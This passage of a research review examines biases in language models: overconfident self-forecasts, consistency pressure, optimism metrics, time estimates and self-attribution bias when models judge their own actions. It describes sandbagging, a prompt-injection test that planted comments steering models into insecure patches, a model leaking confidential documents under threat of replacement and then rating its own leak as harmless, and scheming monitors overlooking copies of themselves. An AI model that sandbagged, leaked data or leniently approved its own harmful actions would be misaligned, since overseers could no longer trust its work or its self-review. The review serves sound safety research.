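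Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose rationally given their estimates, and that the estimates were at fault. The evidence for rationality is that each model accepted contracts above a threshold and declined those below it. They add that every model's utility, the value it appears to place on its total profit, rises with that profit. This second check could not have failed. They calculate utility u at profit w from the threshold p by assuming that the model is indifferent there between accepting and declining, which gives

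p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

For any p between 0 and 1, if one extra dollar has positive value, so does the next. The threshold check is also fairly easy to pass, because the model wrote its estimate just before its decision on the same line, and a model that accepts nearly everything will automatically fit a low threshold. The safer conclusion is that the models mostly accepted when they gave a high chance of success, and that these estimates were too high.

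Overconfidence may also make it easier to detect sandbagging, a safety concern in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model aims for 40% and believes it can answer 80% of the questions correctly. It tries to answer half of them correctly and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If its real ability is 50%, it scores 25%, well below its target. Barkan and colleagues think evaluators could probably detect such undershooting in current models, but this protection would disappear if models became better at predicting their own results.

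### Estimates while the work goes on

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts of its own success improve as it learns more about a task. They used 499 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls on each issue. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not whether it solved the issue.

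All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

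The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the issues they would eventually solve and slowly on those they would fail, which helped to tell the two apart early in the work. Later, their confidence on the failures caught up. When the researchers asked several of these models for a final estimate after submission, the models' AUROC improved significantly, so asking separately about the finished work elicited information that the running estimates had missed.

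This pattern could make an agent persist even if it isn't attached to past effort, because an agent that grows more confident on a failing task has no reason to stop. The agent's confidence may have grown because it mistook activity for progress, or because it kept its new estimates consistent with the earlier ones, which remained in the conversation.

However, models do not always overrate their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to score their own attempts at rebuilding a program from scratch, then compared those scores with the share of hidden tests each attempt passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. Opus 5, a newer model, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. This may be partly because it passed 96.8% of the tests, which left little room to guess too high. In one case where Opus 5 did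 badly, it guessed around 70% but scored 7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed around 70% but scored 14.5%.

### Do models overrate good outcomes in general?

A model could be overconfident about its own work because it expects most things to turn out well. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for such a tendency with 60 short scenarios about other people. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material but feels less sure of some topics. The model estimates the chance that the student passes the exam and, in a separate question, the chance that the student doesn't pass. The two answers should add up to 100. The researchers' score, which they call Skew, is the stated chance of success minus the chance of success implied by the other answer:

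Skew = success − (100 − failure) = success + failure − 100

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, ranging from 4.2 to 16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and scored zero.

The trouble is that swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. Three invented models judging the same exam show what this means:

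| Chance of passing | Chance of failing | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | +10 |
| 20% | 90% | +10 |
| 55% | 55% | +10 |

The first model is optimistic about the student, the second is pessimistic, and the third gives a slightly high probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. Skew doesn't measure optimism, because optimism depends on the difference between the answers and Skew uses only their sum. A positive score shows that the model's answers contradict each other in a particular way, and a tendency to affirm whatever it is asked about could produce that by itself.

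Cho and Koshiyama's own examples show the problem. They introduce the method with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which scores −15 and so counts as pessimism. They also describe a GPT-5.4 answer as pessimistic because it scores −8, when it gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing.

They split Skew into two components, the distance of the average success estimate from 50 and the distance of the average failure estimate from 50. They call it classical optimism when the success estimate is above 50 and the failure estimate is below 50, and pessimism when the reverse is true. They report the components for six models. The table shows these converted back into averages, along with the difference between the two averages.

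| Model | Average for good outcome | Average for bad outcome | Skew | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

None of the six fits the definition of classical optimism. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 fit the definition of pessimism, yet Skew classes both as optimists. Sonnet 4.6, supposedly the most pessimistic of the 16 models, has a less negative balance of good and bad outcomes than either. Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of this, describing GPT-5.4-mini's score as inflation of both answers rather than directional optimism.

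The components can still be used to compare models, because all the models judged the same scenarios. Gemini Flash 3 is more hopeful than Gemini Pro 3.1. But the components can't show that any model is too hopeful, because 50 is only the middle of the scale. If 70% of such students would pass, an average estimate of 54% is too low. The scenarios are invented, so there are no real outcomes to compare the estimates with.

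The effect of post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes finetuning, differed between model families. Comparing models before and after it, Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama pairs. It also rose by 53.5 points in one Gemma model and fell by 2.8 in one Mistral model, though the researchers could read only 11% of the original Mistral model's answers. Cho and Koshiyama say that post-training reduced the bias in all five Qwen pairs, but in two of them Skew moved further from zero, in one case from 0.4 to −15.5.

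The models in each pair share the same pretraining, so post-training must have caused the shifts. This seems to conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that 32 other biases came mainly from pretraining. Skew may be easier for post-training to change than those biases, since learning to answer questions could also teach a model how readily to agree.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether it would help to warn GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and to ask it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They conclude that the warning removed about a third of the model's Skew of 10, but that fraction doesn't reliably measure how well the warning worked, because the average estimate and Skew are different quantities. If only the success estimates had fallen by 3.6 points, Skew would have fallen by 3.6. If the success and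 failure estimates had both fallen by that much, Skew would have fallen by 7.2. If GPT-5.4 had followed the warning by lowering its success estimates and raising its failure estimates by the same amount, Skew would not have changed.

The sign of the score also depends on the type of question. In a smaller test with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. Six of the seven models had negative scores, down to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, which had scored +13.1 when asked for probabilities. They interpret this as caution about acting. However, a model that recommends neither option strongly also gets a negative score, so these models may have been reluctant to recommend doing nothing as well.

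### How long will it take?

In a test of four models, two overestimated how long they would take to finish tasks, which is the opposite of the human planning fallacy. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked the models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text, then timed them. GPT-5's estimate was on average 7.0 times its actual time (median 6.1), and GPT-4o's was 4.4 times (median 3.6). The paper's headline figure of 4 to 7 times comes from these two models. OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B had median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78, so they more often underestimated.

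Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people but have no access to their own speed, which depends on hardware that the prompt does not mention. GPT-5's estimates became more accurate when it reasoned more before answering, largely because the extra reasoning made it slower. The median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 7.8 at minimal effort to 3.8 at high effort.

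The results were less consistent on the six longer tasks, in which the models used tools. GPT-5 finished each task in 41 to 75 seconds and had overestimated the duration of all six, by factors of 5.9 to 26. Four of GPT-4o's runs lasted almost exactly ten minutes, probably because they hit a time limit, and it had underestimated the duration of three of them. A model that works quickly when a task goes well can still badly underestimate how long it will take when it gets stuck.

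AgentTime measures the same thing on a much larger scale, with 222 tasks ranging from exam questions to research projects. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents for a forecast in minutes, then ran each task separately without a time limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median running time | Typical forecast ÷ running time |
|---|---|---|---|
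| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 6 minutes | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 10 minutes | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 13 minutes | 1.3 |

Astra and Fable 5.1 err in the same direction as GPT-5, but their overall error is now fairly small. Their individual forecasts are still poor. Astra's were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.9, and Fable 5.1's by a factor of 2.6. On average, all three agents' forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the time a task took.

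Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found evidence that models do not simply repeat the time a person would take. In an earlier part of their work, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol still underestimated how much faster it was than people.

A model's average time estimate can also be accurate by coincidence. In another early test, Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Both models tended to guess about an hour and a half whatever the task, and Opus 4.8's average was much closer because it happened to work for about that long.

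Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe these results as the reverse of the planning fallacy. The comparison with people is imperfect because an agent's running time ends when the agent decides it has finished, whether or not the work is correct. The students who underestimated the time for their theses had to hand in a complete thesis. An agent might correctly forecast that a good solution needs 15 minutes, stop after six with a bad one, and appear to have overestimated the time. An agent can therefore overestimate both the time and its chance of success, and one that stops too early would do both. Comparing forecasts with running times only for tasks that the agent solved would remove this problem.

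Models can also underestimate the resources a task will require. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents systematically underestimated how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, they would use on a task. Since users often pay by the token, an agent could overestimate how long a task will take while underestimating how much it will cost.

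## Does having given an answer make a model keep it?

The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested may have grown more confident as they worked because their earlier estimates stayed in the conversation. That would be an example of consistency pressure, the influence of a model's earlier statements on its later judgement.

Keeping an answer is often right. A model that was 80% sure and has learned nothing since should still be 80% sure, and it should keep its answer after a weak objection. It should not become 95% sure merely because the answer now appears in the conversation. But if a model has done a long calculation and only the result remains in its context, that result deserves more trust than a new guess. An experimenter looking for consistency pressure therefore needs to know how sure the model was at first and whether the visible answer gives it information it lacked.

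### Showing or hiding the first answer

An experimenter can erase a language model's memory of its answer, which can't be done with a person. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave it 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The model got about three quarters of such questions right.

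In a second message, the researchers gave Gemma advice attributed to another language model, stated the adviser's accuracy (from 50% to 100%) and asked for a final answer. They had invented the adviser and made it agree with the first answer, disagree with it or give no answer. In half of the trials Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead.

The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions, rather than asking it to state its confidence. This let them track its confidence in its first answer even when the prompt no longer included that answer.

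Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The last column of the table compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The 12% in the first row follows from the other averages.

| Adviser | First answer | Changed its answer | Final confidence compared with Bayes' rule |
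|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | Hidden | about 12% | 0 |
| Gives no answer | Visible | 0% | 21 points too high |
| Agrees | Hidden | almost never | 5 points too high |
| Agrees | Visible | 0% | 9 points too high |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | 30 points too low |
| Disagrees | Visible | 39.2% | 9 points too high |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence of bias, because Gemma received no new information in either. When its answer was hidden, its confidence matched its accuracy on average, and it gave a different answer about one time in eight because its choices are partly random. When its answer was visible, it never changed it. Keeping the answer is fine in itself, since switching at random gains nothing, but Gemma's confidence also rose by about 21 points without justification. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, meaning that having already given an answer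 makes the model more confident in it and less likely to change it.

Gemma uses the question when it answers again, rather than just copying its earlier answer, at least when the question is easy. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, which it always gets right, and put the wrong answer in its earlier turn. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials. When the earlier turn contained its real, correct answer, Gemma changed it in only 8.8%. It may rely more on the visible answer when it is less confident, as it often is about latitudes.

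Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs facts the model has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In the most informative control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This suggests that the bias depends on whose answer it is. However, the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to discount its answer, and there was no such warning about Gemma's own answer.

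*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Models similarly rate their own actions leniently. Xiao and Yu, by contrast, found that agents left a dead end just as readily when the notes describing it were presented as their own. Those notes recorded searches and gave no final answer, so ownership may matter more once a model has committed to an answer.

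Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers track whether they are correct, while the confidence it states in words more closely reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. A developer who asks a model how sure it is may therefore learn mainly that it has committed to an answer, rather than how likely that answer is to be correct.

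### Too much weight on disagreement

The largest error in the table is in the opposite direction. When Gemma could not see its first answer and the adviser disagreed with that answer, Gemma's confidence in it fell 30 points more than it should have.

Suppose a model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

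p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

For a model that is 75% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, this gives 56%, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. The result is above one half whenever p is greater than a, so the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence.

When its answer was hidden, Gemma switched far too readily. Against an adviser with 60% accuracy, it should have kept any answer it was more than 60% sure of, but it usually switched unless it was more than 92% sure. Against an adviser with 70% accuracy, that threshold was 96%. Even when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if it was less than 77% sure.

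Kumaran and colleagues also compare how far advice moved Gemma's confidence with the correct change under Bayes' rule. Supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far as it should have, and opposing advice 2.58 times as far. In the example above, an error of the latter size would reduce the model's confidence from 75% to 27% and make it switch. Trials in which the correct change is tiny can inflate this ratio, so the thresholds are better evidence.

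When its answer was visible, Gemma also gave opposing advice about twice as much weight as it should have, even after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from the visible answer. The boost and the extra weight partly cancelled out, so Gemma's final confidence was only 9 points too high. Showing Gemma its answer therefore made its judgement worse unless somebody had contradicted that answer, in which case it made its judgement better.

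The balance between the two errors varies by model. The table shows how often each of four models changed its answer when the adviser disagreed.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |

GPT-4o usually kept an answer it could see, unless the adviser disagreed. When the adviser gave no answer, GPT-4o changed its own in only 0.7% of trials if it could see it, against 35.2% if it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer five times out of six, whether or not it could see it. A user who asked GPT-4o to reconsider would probably have got the same answer again, and one who told it that another model disagreed would probably have got a different one, so neither reply would have been a good check on the first answer.

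These models are from 2024 and 2025, and all except o1-preview answered without reasoning first. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine newer models that reason before they answer. They gave each model 700 multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, they sent the model eight challenges in random order, none of which gave an argument. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an appeal to what most people think, and a suggestion that a particular wrong answer was right.

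GPT-OSS abandoned a correct answer at least once on 30 of the 621 questions it had got right (5%), and GPT-5.1 on 33 of 578 (6%). Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664 (52%), although it had the highest initial accuracy. After abandoning a correct answer, most models eventually returned to it, but Claude 4.5 often switched back and forth. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model, and claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective.

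Li and colleagues attribute half of the failures to "self-doubt" and "social conformity". They assign these labels largely by the type of challenge, so a model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" is counted as showing self-doubt. The labels therefore describe what prompted the change but do little to explain it.

### When the user supplies new facts

Models can also keep an answer after the user has given them good reason to change it. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user asks a question and then supplies the facts needed to answer it one message at a time, and others in which the user begins with wrong figures and corrects them one by one. The model replies after every message, so it writes several answers before it has all the correct information.

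Models do worse when information arrives over several messages than when they get it all in one. Chen and colleagues call the cause contextual inertia, a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning after new information has made it invalid. They had GPT-4o read conversations that ended in a wrong answer and classify the source of each error. It traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies, which were either wrong or reasonable at the time but misleading later. The rest were new mistakes in the last reply. The researchers used only problems that the models solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once.

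This is suggestive, but GPT-4o's classification is only a judgment about what caused the mistakes. If a mistake appears in the second reply and again in the fifth, the model may have copied it from the earlier reply or made it again independently. Blanking out the earlier replies, as Kumaran and colleagues did with first answers, while keeping the user's messages would distinguish these cases.

Chen and colleagues also found that final replies closely resembled the replies before them, to the same degree whether the conversation ended well or badly. They conclude that models follow their earlier reasoning indiscriminately. But close resemblance is weak evidence of inertia, because a good correction also keeps most of the original steps when only one figure has changed.

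Their remedy is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They select conversations in which the model fails more often than it does when all the information comes in one message. Each new final reply then earns a reward for being correct and another for resembling what the model would have written in that easier situation. To calculate the second reward, they give the original model a single message with all the information and find the probability q it assigns to each of the reply's n tokens:

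reward = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

A reply that makes sense only as a continuation of earlier mistakes gets low probabilities and a low reward. Chen and colleagues report that this training works better than standard finetuning, helps with code even when done on mathematics, and doesn't need an external check of the answers. However, the single message leaves out the model's earlier replies along with their mistakes. That suits a mathematics problem, but an agent's earlier turns may contain findings it still needs.

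In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated conversations in which a new fact can overturn the correct answer, using made-up words so that models could not rely on knowledge from training. In a simplified example, kitylus normally glow and Atool is a kitylu, so the answer to "Does Atool glow?" is yes. If the next message says that Atool is an exception, the answer becomes no. The anchoring rate is the share of cases in which the correct answer changed but the model kept its initial answer. Sadhu and colleagues measured it for rules with exceptions, as in this example, and for properties that pass down through a hierarchy of categories. The table shows seven of the ten configurations they tested.

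| Model | Anchoring rate, rules with exceptions | Anchoring rate, hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% |

Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering almost eliminated anchoring. GPT-5.1, run without extended reasoning, anchored often on one type of problem and rarely on the other. A general tendency to keep its earlier answers should have affected both types, so difficulty with the rules themselves probably explains part of its high rate on the first.

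Sadhu and colleagues also gave models facts that either supported or overturned a "yes" the models had just given. On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was 94 percentage points more accurate when the facts supported its answer, and it correctly revised its answer only 3.5% of the time when they overturned it. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the contrary facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it.

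A simpler explanation may be that the model says "yes" to everything. The right answer after a supporting fact is normally "yes", so the model would get those cases right and the others wrong, even if it had no memory of its earlier answers. Giving the model all the facts at once in a new session would show how much of the failure comes from having answered before.

GPT-5.1 was among the steadiest models when Li and colleagues gave them empty criticism, but it was the worst at revising a "yes" in DERELAB. The two tests used different tasks and probably different reasoning settings. Even so, the results show that steadiness under criticism is a poor measure of judgement on its own, because a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on Li and colleagues' test.

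### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o changes its attitudes to fit what it has written, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts people do. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on a neutral topic, and then rate Putin as a leader on four seven-point scales. They told the model that the ratings were an unrelated task and that it should ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

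The essay still had a large effect. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) reports a 1.5-point difference in overall leadership ratings between favourable and critical essays. In a second experiment, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay in half of the 900 runs. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would help them more. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

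| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Neutral topic | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| **Difference between for and against** | **1.76** | **2.32** |

Lehr and colleagues concede that the basic shift may occur because a favourable essay in the context makes favourable text more likely to follow. They argue that this can't explain why the shift was larger when the model had a choice. Essay quality doesn't explain the difference either, because it remained after they adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays. They interpret the result as a functional counterpart of the human sense of self, but don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious.

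But about three quarters of the difference appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) repeated the first experiment with a new condition in which the user supplied the finished essay. GPT-4o's ratings still shifted towards the essay's point of view. Because GPT-4o hadn't written that essay, it had nothing to justify, so the basic shift can be explained without dissonance.

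Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choosing and obeying, so their experiments do not explain the extra effect of choice. They suspect it is one of the many unpredictable effects of small changes in a prompt. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate this critique and maintain that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. Their original experiments used one model and one politician, so repeating the comparison with other topics and several wordings of the choice would test the claim better.

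The effect of choice, if real, may not be humanlike. Dissonance theory predicts that people will show such an effect, but participants in the 39-laboratory replication did not. GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from the many texts that describe the theory.

### Imitating people or continuing the text

Consistency pressure has two common explanations. One is that models imitate the people in their training text, who tend to stand by what they have said. The other is that earlier text makes similar text more likely to follow, whoever wrote it.

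Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, provide some support for the second explanation. They asked two small models to write 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. As each list grew, a model's internal state became a better predictor of what it would write eight tokens later. This suggests that a model's upcoming text becomes more settled as its own output accumulates, even when the task involves no opinion to defend. However, the models always chose the most likely next token, which can make the lists repetitive and therefore easy to predict.

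The experiment with supplied essays also fits the second explanation, since the effect appeared even though the model had not written the essays. Kumaran and colleagues' results fit it less well. The visible answer affected Gemma when the prompt attributed it to Gemma, but not when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model. If any earlier text had the same effect, the attribution should have made no difference.

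The two explanations are compatible, though, because the attribution is itself text in the context. In ordinary writing, people usually repeat an answer they have just given, but they are freer to disagree with an answer they report from somebody else. A model that has learned to predict such text would stick to its own answers more than to other people's, without any wish to appear consistent. As Cummins and colleagues point out, every effect of a prompt works through the context, so showing that the context matters doesn't rule out imitation.

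A visible answer can also be useful evidence of earlier reasoning. If o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, is shown its first answer without the reasoning behind it, giving that answer extra weight may be sensible, so its lower rate of changing its answer is not necessarily a bias. Gemma had answered immediately, so its answer was not evidence of earlier reasoning.

Developers can reduce the effect without knowing which explanation is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* recommends moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how likely the answer is to be correct. This significantly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%, without further training.

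## Do models judge an action more leniently when they have just taken it?

Models are less confident in an answer when it appears in the user's turn instead of their own. Khullar and colleagues asked whether the same change makes models stricter about actions, such as changing a program or forwarding an email. They are concerned about agents that monitor themselves, where one model proposes an action and then decides whether it is safe to carry out. They use "self-attribution bias" to mean rating the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

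### One patch, three formats

The model rates a patch in the same reply that contains it (the same-turn format), in its next reply (previous-turn), or in a new session where a user message presents the patch as a proposed solution (the baseline). All three formats use the same rating scale.

The previous-turn prompt doesn't identify who wrote the patch, so the model can infer this only from the patch's position in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues call this implicit attribution. Attribution is explicit when the prompt includes a statement like "you wrote this". The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, mainly on four tasks.

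| Task | Who produced the action | What the model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a software issue from SWE-bench | The model itself | Whether the patch is correct |
| Fix an issue in files with planted unsafe instructions | The model itself | Security risk, and whether to approve the patch |
| Respond to scam emails, malware pop-ups and ordinary notifications (200 scenarios) | Somebody else | Risk |
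| Process company email under threat of replacement, with a chance to leak documents | The model itself | Risk |

For the second task, the researchers used prompt injection, which means planting text to steer a model. They inserted comments that asked for insecure code and seemed to come from the software's maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so every patch contained a security flaw and should have been rejected. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was implicitly their own. That ratio alone doesn't show how often they approved one, since a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 18% to 90% are both fivefold.

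For the first task, SWE-bench's tests show which patches work. GPT-5 rated the same set of its own patches in three settings. In a new session, its AUROC was 0.99, so it rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of every 100 pairs. Its AUROC was 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where it got about 11 of every 100 pairs wrong.

The figure of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a reviewer that reads patches without running them. One commenter noticed that nearly all the models scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, which would be odd if their ratings tracked correctness that closely. The drop between formats is therefore more informative than the initial 0.99.

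In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new session but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals towards greater strictness were five to ten times rarer, which suggests that the leniency was not just random variation in the ratings. In the computer-use tests, the researchers left out cases in which a model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one. Models may have been most critical in these cases, so leaving them out could exaggerate the bias.

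An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do when it judged insecure code, and found no consistent change in the bias. They suggest that the bias weakened in some cases because the reasoning that led to the code was no longer in the context, which made the model less able to recognise the code as its own.

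### Why raising only the bad ratings does more harm

The self-rating formats raised GPT-5's scores for failing patches more than its scores for working ones. A made-up set of six patches shows why this is worse than raising every score by the same amount.

| Patch | Outcome | Rating in a new session | Every rating 2 higher | Working patches 1 higher, failing patches 4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
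| A | works | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| B | works | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| C | works | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| D | fails | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| E | fails | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| F | fails | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With the original ratings, a developer can accept every patch that scores at least 6 and make no mistakes. If every rating rises by 2, the developer can raise the threshold to 8 and still make no mistakes. With the last set of ratings, no threshold separates the good patches from the bad ones. Rejecting all three bad patches would take a threshold of 10, which would also reject all three good ones.

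This pattern doesn't necessarily mean that models favor their failures in particular, because working patches already score near the top of the scale and their ratings have less room to rise. Under either explanation, the inflated ratings make the model less reliable as a reviewer to the same degree.

Tests on ready-made examples can miss this damage. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was usually much weaker when the model judged actions by another model or a person. Suppose a developer tests a self-review prompt on other models' patches, gets the ratings in the first column, and sets the approval threshold at 6. When the model then reviews its own patches, it gives ratings like those in the last column and approves all three failures.

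Self-review in the same conversation is still attractive because it is simple and the server can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. A new session has to process everything again.

### The rater, the author or the repetition?

To illustrate the difference between a model's own work and others' work, the researchers mainly compare GPT-5 rating its own code with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. Sonnet's AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the prompt presented the code as Sonnet's own, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for GPT-5. This comparison is flawed because it changes both the rater and whether the rater wrote the code, and Sonnet may simply be less sensitive to the format. The researchers also state in their methods section that they present no same-turn results for other models' work, but one of these figures is such a result.

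A better comparison has each model rate its own patches and other models' patches. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment, asked for one in a comment on the study, because a method of training models to confess their misbehaviour uses the previous-turn format. Some models are harsher raters than others, and some write patches that deserve more suspicion, so Wu proposed a calculation that removes both differences. Let S(A, B) be the average suspicion that model A assigns to model B's actions. For two models M and N, the leniency towards their own work is

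½[S(M, N) + S(N, M)] − ½[S(M, M) + S(N, N)]

Each model appears once as rater and once as author in each bracket. If the rater's harshness and the quality of the author's work have additive effects on the score, both cancel and only the leniency remains.

The paper responds with a grid in which models rate one another's patches. In new sessions, models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards others'. In the self-rating formats, scores rose mainly when the rater had written the patch. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and Sonnet, because the same raters appear throughout. It also rules out the idea that a model overrates its patch only because it can't see its own mistake, since the same model could see it in a new session.

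Another commenter wondered whether the effect comes from the patch appearing twice in the context or from the process that led up to the patch. Repetition is unlikely to be the cause in the code test, because the printed previous-turn prompt contains the patch only once. The grid results are evidence against both explanations, because another model's patch in the same position usually had little effect.

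The pattern is less regular outside code. The researchers also presented identical essays on ethical dilemmas either neutrally or as the model's own. They report that favourable shifts were more common, but their table of average shifts shows a favourable shift for only three of the ten models. The other seven judged essays attributed to them more strictly, Gemma 3 27B by 2.4 points out of 10. The models had not written these essays, so the result fits the claim that the bias depends on real authorship. It also shows that an essay's position in the conversation doesn't make every model more lenient.

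AI control researchers worry that a scheming model might deliberately overlook harmful actions by copies of itself. Khullar and colleagues found a similar failure in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. A monitor's approval of its own bad actions is therefore only weak evidence that it is scheming, and even a model shown not to be scheming may be unreliable at monitoring itself.

### Does it matter who the prompt says the author is?

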